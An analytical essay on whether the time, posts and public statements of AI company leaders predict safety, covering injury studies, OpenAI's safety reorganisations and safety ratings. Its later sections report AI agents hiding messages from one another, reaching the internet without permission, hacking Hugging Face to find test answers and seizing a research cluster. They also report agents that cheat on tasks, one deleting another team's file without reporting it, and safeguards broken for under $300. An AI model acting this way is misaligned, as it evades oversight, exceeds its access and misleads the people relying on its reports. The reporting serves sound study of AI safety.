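Experience outside the company may also help. In *Leading safely*, Zhang, Molchanov and colleagues (2025) scored chief executives on how many positions, companies and industries they had worked in, and on whether they had previously been a chief executive or worked for a conglomerate. They called those above the year's median generalists. Workplaces under generalists had 0.98 fewer injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers, or 12.7% of the average rate of 7.7. A founder who has spent a whole career at one company would score low.

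Differences like this matter to a workforce of thousands but are little help in judging a single company. Injury rates vary so much that the gap is only 0.15 standard deviations. If rates follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen workplace under a generalist chief executive would have a lower injury rate than one under another kind of chief executive about 54% of the time. Zhang and colleagues cite Elon Musk as an exception. He is a well-known generalist, but his rocket company, SpaceX, has faced scrutiny over its safety record.

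A study of more than 500 chief executives, led by researchers at Concordia University, found a larger difference. Companies run by executives who had grown up amid severe floods, hurricanes or earthquakes had about 24% fewer injuries than comparable companies, according to Claims Journal (2026). In Spence's terms, a childhood disaster is an index, because nobody can acquire one later. The researchers suggest that early hardship fosters empathy, and their tests indicated that risk aversion didn't explain the difference.

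A company can also have a good safety record for selfish reasons. Zhang and colleagues mention research that found better workplace safety under chief executives perceived as greedy, apparently because accidents threaten the executives' own reputations and finances.

### Do these chief executives make companies safer?

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that safer companies may prefer to hire generalists as chief executives, or that something else about a company could lead it both to hire one and to have fewer accidents. For example, a board that insists on a wide search for a new chief executive might also insist on good safety equipment.

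To get around this, they compared injury rates in the three years before and after a change of chief executive with those at similar companies. They also looked separately at departures due to retirement, illness, death and similar causes, which are less likely to be a response to bad management. These tests are sensible but rest on only 24 matched pairs for changes to a generalist and 33 for changes away from one. The childhood disaster study is less exposed to this problem, since few boards ask candidates whether they lived through a disaster as children. However, a board could still choose someone for a temperament that the disaster helped to form.

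Four of the studies, by Bradley, Haga, Qian and Zhang and their respective colleagues, also used the same injury records, which the US workplace safety regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), collected from 2002 to 2011. Any flaw in those records would affect all four studies. And if researchers test 20 traits that make no difference, they should expect one to pass the usual 5% test by luck.

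The samples are also smaller than they look. Zhang and colleagues have 64,530 yearly workplace records and calculate their main margin of error as if each were a separate piece of evidence, even though workplaces in the same company share a chief executive. The link remains when the researchers average the workplaces in each company. That partly answers the objection, but the same chief executive is still counted again every year.

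Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The role of leadership and governance in occupational safety and health* (2026) summarises a review of 80 studies, only one of which was a randomised trial. It concludes that senior managers can improve safety, but the reviewers didn't assess the quality of the studies or search for the word "founder". They also seem to have mistaken Haga and colleagues' 31,924 yearly workplace records for people, since the summary refers to "almost 32,000 participants".

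*Collaboration, workplace practice adoption and performance* (Brahm and colleagues, 2026) provides better causal evidence from a field experiment in 12,761 small and medium-sized firms. The researchers encouraged owners or managers to work with their employees on safety. The firms provided more safety training, and their accidents became less frequent and less severe. The programme worked better where managers were well informed about safety and where each supervisor oversaw fewer people.

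So involving leaders can reduce accidents, at least when they work with people who know the dangers. This doesn't conflict with the European finding about owners, because managing safety alone is quite different. The experiment didn't separate the effect of the leader's hours from that of the employees' help. In a firm of 40 people, the owner can also walk over to a dangerous machine and have it fixed, without the long chain that Tucker and colleagues described.

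### Injuries that nobody records

Employers supply the injury figures that OSHA collects, and they have reasons to leave some injuries out. The Lloyd's Register Foundation warns that linking a chief executive's pay to safety may lead to under-reporting. Haga and colleagues argue that chief executives benefit personally from low injury rates and that powerful ones are better at getting employees to take safety seriously. Powerful chief executives might be just as effective at discouraging employees from reporting minor injuries.

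A little under-reporting could produce some of these results. If workplaces under generalists were as dangerous as the others but recorded only about 87 of every 100 injuries the others would have recorded, Zhang and colleagues would have found the same 12.7% difference.

Their data allow a rough check on whether under-reporting explains the result. Companies can hide minor injuries more easily than ones that keep people off work or force them to change jobs, so under-reporting should produce a smaller difference for serious injuries. Before adjusting for anything else, the quarter of workplaces whose chief executives had the broadest experience had fewer injuries than the quarter with the narrowest, and the difference was about 12% of the average both for all injuries and for serious ones. Under-reporting is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, unless these companies hide serious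 injuries just as easily as minor ones.

Tucker and colleagues asked employees about their own injuries instead of using employers' records. Employees can forget or exaggerate, but they have less reason than their employers to protect the chief executive's reputation.

### Frequent accidents and rare disasters

The average workplace in Zhang and colleagues' sample had about 280 employees, so at the average injury rate it would have had around 22 injuries a year. With thousands of workplaces, that is enough to detect fairly small differences. Disasters are so much rarer that a company's record provides far less information about them.

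Suppose a careful company has a 1% chance of a disaster each year and a careless one has a 2% chance. Over ten years, the careful company has a 90% chance of avoiding a disaster and the careless one an 82% chance. If a company is initially equally likely to be either, ten years without a disaster raise the probability that it is careful from 50% to only about 53%.

A company with few small accidents may not be good at preventing large ones. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. A panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, later found that BP had mistaken its falling rate of personal injuries for evidence that it was controlling the risk of fires and explosions. Precautions that prevent many injuries, such as wearing gloves and holding handrails, don't prevent explosions caused by faulty pressure gauges.

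Executives from BP and Transocean were visiting Transocean's Deepwater Horizon rig on the day in 2010 when it exploded, killing 11 people. They had come partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without a lost-time injury. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins has argued that during their tour they paid attention to everyday hazards such as slips and falls, and not to whether the well was under control. Their calendars would have shown the visit as several hours of safety work.

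The injury studies could also *underestimate* how much a chief executive matters to rare disasters at an AI company. A chief executive has limited influence over how a warehouse worker lifts a heavy box, and that influence weakens at each level of management. But a chief executive may personally decide whether to release a model that has failed a safety test, and no supervisor can make up for a bad decision.

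## What is known about leaders' time and roles at AI companies

The head of an AI company can personally stop a release, so knowing how that person spends the week should be more useful than knowing the same about the head of a supermarket chain. Very little of it is public, and what there is comes in four grades:

- *Hours*: someone gives a figure or a share for the time a leader spends on something.
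- *Reporting line*: the head of a team answers to a particular leader. The two probably meet regularly, but outsiders don't know for how long.
- *Title*: a leader holds a safety post or a seat on a safety committee, which may take up every working day or a few afternoons a year.
- *Statement*: a leader says what he or she cares about or plans to focus on.

| Item | Date | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei spends a third to 40% of his time on Anthropic's culture | February 2026 | Hours, on culture |
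| Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, spends most of his time writing code | March 2026 | Hours, on code |
| OpenAI's safety teams answer to Sam Altman, then stop doing so | Until March 2026 | Reporting line |
| Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, co-leads its Superalignment team | 2023–2024 | Title |
| Altman sits on OpenAI's safety committee | May–September 2024 | Title |
| Jared Kaplan is in charge of Anthropic's safety framework | From October 2024 | Title |
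| Shane Legg leads a safety council at Google DeepMind | 2025 | Title |
| Altman says he will focus more on safety | May 2025 | Statement |

Only two of these items are about hours, and neither is about hours spent on safety.

Such figures can also go out of date quickly. The figure for Brockman comes from *OpenAI*, The Information's chart of who runs the company, by Palazzolo, Muppidi and Gardizy. About a week after the chart was last updated, he took over product work when another executive went on medical leave, according to Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026). By August he was meeting more customers and teams than ever, a source told Axios for *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

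### Amodei's 40%

Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in an interview that he probably spends "a third, maybe 40%" of his time keeping Anthropic's culture healthy. He explained that with 2,500 employees it had become harder to be directly involved in training models, launching them and building products. He considered culture a better use of his time because it affected everyone's work.

He described much of this work as talking and writing to staff. Every two weeks he speaks to the whole company for an hour about three or four topics, such as new models, the industry and geopolitics, and then takes questions. He also posts comments on the company's internal chat, often in reply to worries staff raised in surveys. He wants employees to trust one another and believe the company is sincere about its mission.

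Amodei's 40% figure is neither a minimum nor a maximum for the time he spends on safety. In a 60-hour week, 40% is 24 hours. Although Anthropic says its mission is to make the arrival of powerful AI go safely, those hours could go entirely to morale and teamwork, and the other 36 to investors, customers and products, leaving no time for safety. But the other 36 hours need not go to running a business. If they went to test results and safeguards, and every talk about the mission counted as safety work, he would spend all his time on safety.

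More realistic guesses also vary widely. If he spent a tenth of his culture time and a twentieth of the rest on safety, that would be 4.2 hours, or 7% of the week. If he spent half of his culture time and a quarter of the rest on it, that would be 21 hours, or 35%.

Time spent on culture could still matter for safety, because employees who trust the chief executive may be quicker to report a worrying test result. But in the hospital trials, asking staff about problems did little good by itself, so it would help to know what Amodei does with the worries he hears.

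He also told Patel that he feared making a critical decision in two minutes, based on a half-page memo someone brings to his office. The daily calls in Bandiera and colleagues' study would not have recorded such a decision.

*Anthropic's Dario Amodei says he spends up to 40% of his time* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) restates the estimate as "almost half his time" within a few lines. The same article reports that Anthropic had just weakened its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, by dropping a pledge to stop training its AI beyond a certain level of capability unless it could guarantee that its safety measures were adequate. Anthropic blamed competition and a lack of regulation. There is no earlier figure for Amodei's time, so it is unclear whether his attention to safety had also changed.

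### Founders in safety posts

Among the large developers, Anthropic seems to have the most founders in safety posts. In October 2024, Kaplan took over from another founder, Sam McCandlish, as Responsible Scaling Officer, the person in charge of carrying out the framework. Under that month's version of the framework, Kaplan and Amodei decided together whether a model's safeguards were good enough. Chris Olah, also a founder, leads research into what happens inside the models. These posts give founders a direct say in safety decisions, but Anthropic still weakened its pledge.

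Legg, one of DeepMind's three founders, is Google DeepMind's chief AGI scientist. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people.) In April 2025 the company said he led its AGI Safety Council, which looks at extreme risks from AGI. The company didn't say how often the council met.

Mark Zuckerberg is the only founder still at Meta and has no safety title. In July 2025 he wrote that Meta would have to be rigorous about the risks of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, but this statement doesn't show how much time he spends on safety. Elon Musk has warned about AI for over a decade, but xAI's best-known safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, is not a founder. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, left in August 2025 to start an investment firm that would support safety research.

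Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence, which soon raised $1 billion (Fortune, 2024). The company says that its only product will be a safe superintelligence, so under a broad definition everything Sutskever does at work is safety work. A researcher classifying his time under a stricter definition would have to separate the hours spent making the system safer from those spent making it more powerful, and in this kind of research they may be the same hours.

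Anthropic's founders had also left OpenAI. They were safety researchers who disagreed with its direction, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. Founders who want to work on safety can therefore leave to do so elsewhere. A departure for that reason is probably better evidence of how seriously the company treats safety than any record of how the remaining founders spend their time, although founders also leave over money, ambition and personal quarrels.

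### The Superalignment team

Sutskever had already put much of his time into safety at OpenAI, where he was chief scientist. *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced that he would lead a new team with Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, and make its work his main research focus. The team had four years to find a way to control AI much smarter than people, and OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had already secured.

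A founder was giving the problem his own time, and OpenAI had promised the team a specific share of its computing power, the company's scarcest resource. To outsiders, these were strong signs of commitment. In principle the promise constrained OpenAI, but outsiders couldn't see how much computing power the team received, so the company could break it with little risk of embarrassment.

In May 2024 about half a dozen people familiar with OpenAI's Superalignment team told Fortune (2024) that the company had never kept its promise of computing power for the team. Teams got a computing budget every quarter and could ask for more in between, but OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, told the team about the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. Neither replied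 to Fortune, and OpenAI didn't immediately respond to Quartz. In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of The New Yorker put the team's share of computing power at about 1% to 2%, according to Tech Brew.

OpenAI has a partial defence, because its promise covered only the computing power it had secured by July 2023, which would have become a smaller share of the total as the company bought more. But for 1–2% of the later total to equal 20% of the July 2023 total, OpenAI's computing power would have had to grow ten- to twentyfold in the ten months the team existed. OpenAI could also have meant to provide most of the promised computing power in later years, but it closed the team within the first year.

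Sutskever and Leike resigned within days of each other in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the rest of the team into its wider research groups. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that he had for some time disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities. Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial" (Fortune, 2024).

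The two had led the same team, so their statements are hard to reconcile. Leike's deserves more weight because the reports about computing power support it and a departing founder has obvious reasons to be polite.

In this case, a founder's time was a poor guide to the company's commitment, because Sutskever's hours reflected his own priorities and other people controlled the computing budget. However, Sutskever helped the board dismiss Altman in November 2023. Altman returned within days, and Sutskever, who later said he regretted his part, probably had much less influence afterwards. A chief scientist on good terms with the chief executive might have achieved more with the same hours.

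### Altman joins a committee and leaves it

Later in May 2024, Altman took on a formal safety role. *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024) reported that Altman and three other directors would sit on a new Safety and Security Committee. The committee had 90 days to review OpenAI's safeguards and could only make recommendations to the full board.

His membership didn't stop safety staff leaving. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left the company in April, told Fortune (2024) in August that only about 16 of the about 30 people who had been working on AGI safety remained. He described those who left as "individually giving up". Some of them left before the committee existed.

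In September Altman left the committee, and Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*, reported that the committee could now supervise the safety evaluation of new models and delay a launch until OpenAI had dealt with its concerns. Morris thought the company had removed Altman to avoid a conflict of interest.

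In May, Altman helped write the committee's advice, but the committee could only advise a board to which he also belonged. In September, it gained the power to delay OpenAI's products, and Altman no longer had a vote on its decisions. Tracking the chief executive's formal involvement in safety would therefore have shown an improvement in May and a setback in September, while the committee's powers suggest the opposite.

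### From direct oversight to delegation

In May 2025, Altman hired Fidji Simo to run OpenAI's applications. In a message to staff that OpenAI (2025) published, he said he would increase his focus on "Research, Compute, and Safety Systems" and that all three would continue to report directly to him.

That August, an article in The Verge, *The power shift inside OpenAI*, listed the head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, among the five people Altman expected to keep as direct reports. Altman said he needed to delegate because he couldn't run four companies.

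A direct report may get very little of a chief executive's time. If Altman met Heidecke for an hour a week and did no other safety work, safety would have taken up 1.7% of a 60-hour week. Even if his promise to focus more on safety was sincere, it could have meant only one more hour a week.

Direct oversight did not protect every safety team either. In early 2026, while Altman still had that oversight, OpenAI broke up its mission alignment team and moved the seven members elsewhere, as Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported. Altman had announced the appointment of the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, less than 18 months earlier.

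In March 2026, Altman gave up direct oversight of safety and security to concentrate on fundraising and data centres. Safety moved under research, and security moved under scaling, the part of the company that builds its computing infrastructure. He had promised about ten months earlier to pay more attention to safety.

The next month, according to The Decoder, Altman told The New Yorker that his "vibes don't really fit" with much traditional AI safety work. This is fairly good evidence for a public statement, because a chief executive who wanted to look committed to safety would not have said it. But the remark may refer only to a particular community and its way of thinking, and Altman could dislike both while still wanting thorough safety tests.

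Mark Chen, the head of research, had some claim to take over safety because his duties already included it when OpenAI reorganised its leadership in March 2025, according to heise online's *All about global growth*. His duties also included bringing research and product development closer together, apparently so that products could reach the market faster, which gave him a reason to want quick releases even before he took over safety.

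### The merger in July

In July 2026 OpenAI went further and put its safety and research teams under one person. Mia Glaese, its head of alignment, became vice-president of research and safety. Heidecke left, and Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems, reporting to Glaese. The newsletter aidatumpoint pointed out in *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* that Glaese reports to Chen. Assuming Chen still reported to Altman, the head of safety systems had gone in four months from reporting directly to the chief executive to being three levels below him.

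Chen gave the company's reasons in a memo to staff that WIRED obtained. "The demands on safety continue to increase," he wrote, because OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them at shorter intervals. He wanted safety staff to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. The argument is a serious one, because a team that first sees a model two weeks before launch can recommend a delay or extra safeguards, while a team that helps to train it might prevent problems before they arise.

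Critics replied that a safety team inside research has less independence, and less power to delay or block a product, than one that reports separately. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* sets out both positions. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model supports the critics, since it implies that easily measured work and hard-to-measure work should go to different people. Glaese is now responsible for both research, which can be measured by benchmark scores and launch dates, and safety, which is harder to measure because good work often means that an accident didn't happen.

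OpenAI also faced criticism in 2024, when it folded the Superalignment team into research. One objection was that the new structure appeared to put more power directly under Altman, as Aaron Holmes wrote in The Information. By 2026 critics objected to the distance between safety and the top of the company. These objections are compatible, because a safety team needs both access to the chief executive and some protection from him, and we can't tell from Altman's place on an organisation chart whether the team had either.

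A month after the merger, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also split up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

### Before and after March 2026

Altman's change of role lets us compare OpenAI before and after it. If a chief executive's direct oversight is a good sign of commitment, safety at OpenAI should have got worse once his oversight ended. The table shows what we would expect to see under a simple version of that prediction.

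| Expected after March 2026 | What happened | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety leaders leave | Heidecke, Achiam, the former safety lead Sandhini Agarwal and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left by mid-August | Yes |
| Safety teams lose independence | OpenAI merged safety with research in July | Yes |
| Models come out faster | Chen wrote in July that release cycles had become much shorter | Yes |
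| More goes wrong | Models under test broke into another company's systems in July | Yes |
| OpenAI becomes less willing to accept delay | It paused some training, put its largest planned run on hold and later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due for release in October | No |

Four out of five looks impressive until one asks what would have happened anyway.

Departures and reorganisations were common before March. The Next Web lists three safety teams that OpenAI had closed by then: Superalignment in May 2024, AGI Readiness in October 2024 and mission alignment in February 2026. That is three closures in the 32 months after OpenAI announced Superalignment, or about one every 11 months. One merger in the eight months after March is close to that rate.

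A new wave of safety staff departures from OpenAI in 2026 is a bad sign, but Kokotajlo's figures suggest that almost half of the AGI safety staff left in 2024, when Altman sat on the safety committee for part of the year. Common Dreams' *Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers* (2026) reported that in October 2026, after reports that OpenAI had dismissed safety experts, a campaigner accused Altman of calling for slower development while "allegedly firing the very people hired to keep us safe". That remains an allegation. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, also resigned around this time.

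Chen gave faster releases as a reason for the July merger, so the pace of work may have caused the reorganisation. It could also have contributed to the March change, if competition was forcing OpenAI both to release models sooner and to find more money and chips.

The July incident is the only safety outcome in the table. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account. In May and June, AI agents in training discovered that they could leave messages for one another on a server meant for installing software. They also used the server to reach the internet, which OpenAI hadn't allowed. In July, agents taking a difficult hacking test looked for the answers online. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and later gained control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

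In late May, one OpenAI team had noticed an agent using the message board, as well as some forbidden internet access. The leaders who dealt with a related server failure on 5 July didn't know the message board existed. They had the server rebuilt and let the tests resume. OpenAI had software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but hadn't applied it to these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

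OpenAI's account of this failure doesn't mention reporting lines, but the March change may have contributed. Safety and security had both reported to Altman, and now they belonged to different parts of the company, which might have made it harder for a warning to pass between them. A single boss over both teams would have helped only if the warning had reached him and he had understood it. The flaws in the server may also have existed long before March and gone unnoticed until agents became capable of finding them. Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI still hadn't disclosed everything about the incident.

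The delays are the best evidence against the simple prediction. OpenAI says the pause in training, and the security and alignment work that went with it, came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research". A company that had stopped caring about safety would have tried to avoid that. But a public failure gives every company a reason to be careful for a while. If, to use invented figures, 90% of companies committed to safety and 60% of the others would pause after such an incident, the pause would raise the probability that OpenAI is committed from 50% to only 60%.

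An earlier pause may be slightly better evidence. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company suspended internal access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that existing tests hadn't caught. OpenAI restored limited access once it had new tests and monitoring. Outsiders had apparently not heard about these failures, so there was less pressure to act. But OpenAI chose to publish this account and may have kept others private.

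Too much else changed in 2026 for the comparison to be a fair test. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. Simo went on leave in April and later stepped down, Brockman took over much of her work, and the chief revenue officer and former chief operating officer both left. Forty-two state attorneys general opened an investigation. The models also became better at hacking, so the same level of care would have led to more incidents. Most importantly, Altman may not have cut his time on safety, and after the break-in he may well have spent more time on it than he ever did when the safety teams reported to him.

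Comparing OpenAI with a similar company whose chief executive kept the same role would remove some of these problems. Anthropic is the nearest match, and it weakened its main safety pledge in February 2026 without any known change in Amodei's duties. Anthropic gave competition as the reason. OpenAI faced the same competition, so it might have merged its teams and shortened its release cycles in 2026 even if Altman had kept his direct oversight.

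## Safety ratings of AI companies compared with leaders' statements

Finding out whether leaders who worry about safety tend to run safer companies requires scoring several companies on the same scale, so OpenAI's history alone is not enough. The *AI Safety Index* (summer 2026), now in its fourth edition, provides such scores. It is published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The Index records what leaders say about the dangers of AI, but has no data on how they spend their time.

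### How the Index works

The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. They drew on company documents, news reports, standard safety tests and a survey that five of the companies answered, and sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven reviewers, mostly AI professors or AI governance specialists, then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew about.

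Reviewers graded companies against written standards, not against one another. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the letter grades to numbers (4 for an A, 3 for a B, down to 0 for an F), averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, and then averaged the six domains for an overall score.

The table gives results overall and for three of the domains. *Information sharing* includes leaders' public statements, *current harms* covers test results and reported incidents, and *existential safety* covers preparation for AI that could match or exceed human abilities.

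| Company | Overall | Information sharing | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | B+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | B− | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | B− | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | D− | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D−) | D | C− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D−) | D | C− | F |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | D− | D− | F |
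| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | D− | F | F |

The institute's text gives OpenAI a C+ overall, but its table gives a C, which is consistent with how it rounded the other scores. The companies' ratings differ a lot, though even Anthropic got only a D+ for existential safety.

### What leaders say and what their companies do

One of the Index's main findings is that leaders' "reassuring public messaging" at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI differs from how the companies do business and respond to proposed laws. The Future of Life Institute concludes that stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

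Most of the evidence is in two appendix indicators. One covers how often, specifically and prominently a company and its leaders talk about catastrophic risks, and the other covers the company's position on AI safety laws.

The clearest contradiction at OpenAI came in 2023, when Sam Altman urged the US Senate to require licences and outside audits for AI while OpenAI lobbied European officials to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act. His statements have since moved closer to the lobbying. In 2025 he told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. Altman's recent statements reflect OpenAI's position fairly well, and better than his more famous early warnings did.

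OpenAI's record is mixed. In 2026 it endorsed SB 315, an Illinois AI safety bill. The report's evidence against OpenAI is also inconsistent. The main text says that OpenAI opposed SB 53, a California law on transparency about AI risks, but the appendix lists "No public stance". The appendix also quotes a letter in which OpenAI asked California's governor to align state rules with federal and global ones, a milder form of resistance.

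At Google, the gap is partly between two executives. Demis Hassabis has said that the world should take AI's risks as seriously as climate change, and has called deception by AI "incredibly dangerous". Sundar Pichai, his boss, told a 2025 summit that the biggest risk could be missing out. Google opposed SB 1047, an earlier California safety bill, and trade groups that represent it opposed SB 53 and SB 315. A trade group doesn't speak for every member on every bill, but the opposition is fairly consistent. Hassabis may be sincere and still have little say over Google's lobbying, in which case his statements and the time he spends on safety wouldn't predict it.

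Elon Musk is in charge of xAI, so he has no such excuse for how little visible work it has done on safety. His messages about AI are clearly not "reassuring". He called it humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014, supported SB 1047 in 2024 and told a jury in 2026 that AI "could kill us all". Yet the reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and the company took no public position on SB 53 or SB 315.

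The headline finding leaves out Anthropic, although the appendix describes something similar at the company. Dario Amodei puts the chance of a catastrophic outcome at roughly 25%. According to the appendix, leaders' conviction and the company's commitment "have begun to move in opposite directions" because Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause. The reviewers may have thought Anthropic's support for SB 53 and SB 315 made up for this. They may also have been more lenient with a company they already thought well of.

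### Do warnings go with better scores?

Sorting the nine companies into two groups gives a rough test of how much leaders' statements reveal. Amodei, Altman, Hassabis, Musk, and Peng Zhang of the Chinese developer Z.ai have publicly treated extreme risks from AI as serious, so their companies form the first group. Leaders in the second group say little about such risks or dismiss them. Mark Zuckerberg has shown less urgency about existential risk than about present harms, the heads of Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek rarely discuss the subject, and Arthur Mensch of the French company Mistral has said that such warnings are often "distraction tactics".

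The first group has an average score of 1.70 and the second 0.75, a difference of nearly a whole letter grade. The correlation between warning and score is 0.59, so leaders' statements do seem to predict safety ratings somewhat. With only nine companies, however, the correlation would have to be at least 0.67 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

The result also depends heavily on how one classifies Zhang's company, Z.ai. Zhang is the only one of the nine chief executives to have signed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. But Z.ai's corporate communications don't discuss extreme risks, so someone else could reasonably put the company in the second group. The correlation would then rise to 0.70 and become statistically significant.

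Z.ai is also an example of strong statements backed by little action. It has published no safety framework, and the reviewers gave it an F in three of the six domains. A signature commits the signer to little while no government is close to imposing such a ban.

Leaders' statements count towards the overall score, which explains part of the link between warnings and scores. The direct effect is small, because the statements are one of ten indicators in one of six domains. If reviewers weighted all ten equally, going from an F to an A on that indicator would add about 0.07 (4 ÷ 60) to the overall score, while the two groups differ by 0.95.

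A leader's silence is hard to interpret. The Chinese government reportedly told DeepSeek not to talk to the media without approval, so Liang Wenfeng's silence may have nothing to do with his views.

### Commitment on paper

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives xAI 50% and Google DeepMind 10% for "tone from the top", its measure of leaders' commitment. The Index ranks the two companies in the opposite order, with 2.01 for Google DeepMind and 0.65 for xAI. Tone was one of 65 criteria that researchers from the non-profit SaferAI scored from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard).

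The SaferAI researchers looked only at what each framework says. xAI's framework declares that the company takes safety seriously and warns that advanced AI could help people make weapons or could escape human control. Google DeepMind's mostly describes itself as an addition to Google's existing safety practices. This drier introduction reveals very little about Hassabis.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* acknowledges that it gave companies credit for making a commitment without judging whether the commitment was well designed or whether the company kept it. It excluded research papers and companies' reports about individual models so that companies that publish a lot wouldn't have an advantage, and because a framework is a formal promise about the future, whereas a research paper may describe something a company did once.

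xAI shows how far text and conduct can diverge. Its framework promised to share the results of safety evaluations, but it released its Grok 4 model without the usual report. An earlier draft of the framework had also set specific limits for dangerous capabilities. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's limits on hacking, and the final version, published the month after the model came out, left the limits out. None of this affects a score for tone.

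The two ratings mostly agree on the frameworks as a whole. Of the five companies that appear in both, Anthropic comes first, OpenAI second and xAI last in each, while Google DeepMind and Meta swap third and fourth place. Google DeepMind scored 20% overall and xAI 16%, but the gap was wider for measures meant to reduce risk, such as security and safeguards against misuse, where Google DeepMind scored 27% and xAI 5%.

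This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Index's domain on safety frameworks borrows SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence. The contrast within xAI's own scores is still useful, because the company did well on the part of the framework that is easiest to write and badly on the part that would take the most resources to carry out. Leaders' tone is therefore a very poor guide to how committed a company is to safety.

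### How the models behave

Both ratings depend on people's judgement of documents. Another approach is to test the models themselves. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train models on them.

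*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a case in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting what it had done.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%, and its Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives a rate of 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7. A rater who tested only one of these Gemini models would therefore place Google far ahead of xAI if it was Gemini 4 Neon, but behind if it was Gemini 3.8 Flash.

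The same people lead Google and Google DeepMind whichever model one tests. Hassabis might have spent more time on safety while his staff developed the later model, but this is unlikely to explain most of the gap. The Flash model belongs to Google's line of faster, cheaper models and to an older generation. Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen make a fairer comparison because they belong to the same generation and their Gray Swan reports are dated six days apart. Hydrogen cheated in 18.6% of runs, still more than twice as often as Neon. The cause is probably something much more specific than the chief executive's attention, such as a model's size or the behaviour that engineers rewarded in training.

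Models from one company don't always differ this much. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute, a British government body, published cheating rates from its tests of hacking ability, which it ran 475 times on each model. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, three OpenAI models cheated in 11.4%, 12.6% and 14.1% of runs. Differences this small could easily be chance with that number of runs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 9.1%. The institute used an AI monitor to find the cheating and warns that the monitor may have missed some.

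Anthropic therefore did better than OpenAI in July. OpenAI did better in Gray Swan's tests, with 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The tests and models were different, so this doesn't mean that OpenAI overtook Anthropic in five months. Because the order changed, neither result is a safe basis for deciding which company's leaders care more about safety.

A test of safeguards groups the companies in yet another way. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research group FAR.AI reports that attackers could break the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, while those of Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. This test puts Google in the same group as xAI, although the Index rates Google more than a full grade higher.

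OpenAI could have reduced cheating for purely commercial reasons, because customers don't want an agent that deletes other people's files or pretends to have finished the job. It achieved the lowest cheating rate about eight months after Altman gave up direct oversight of its safety teams. This shows that a company can do well on this measure without its CEO directly overseeing those teams, though it doesn't show that Altman's oversight was useless.

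### Credit for openness

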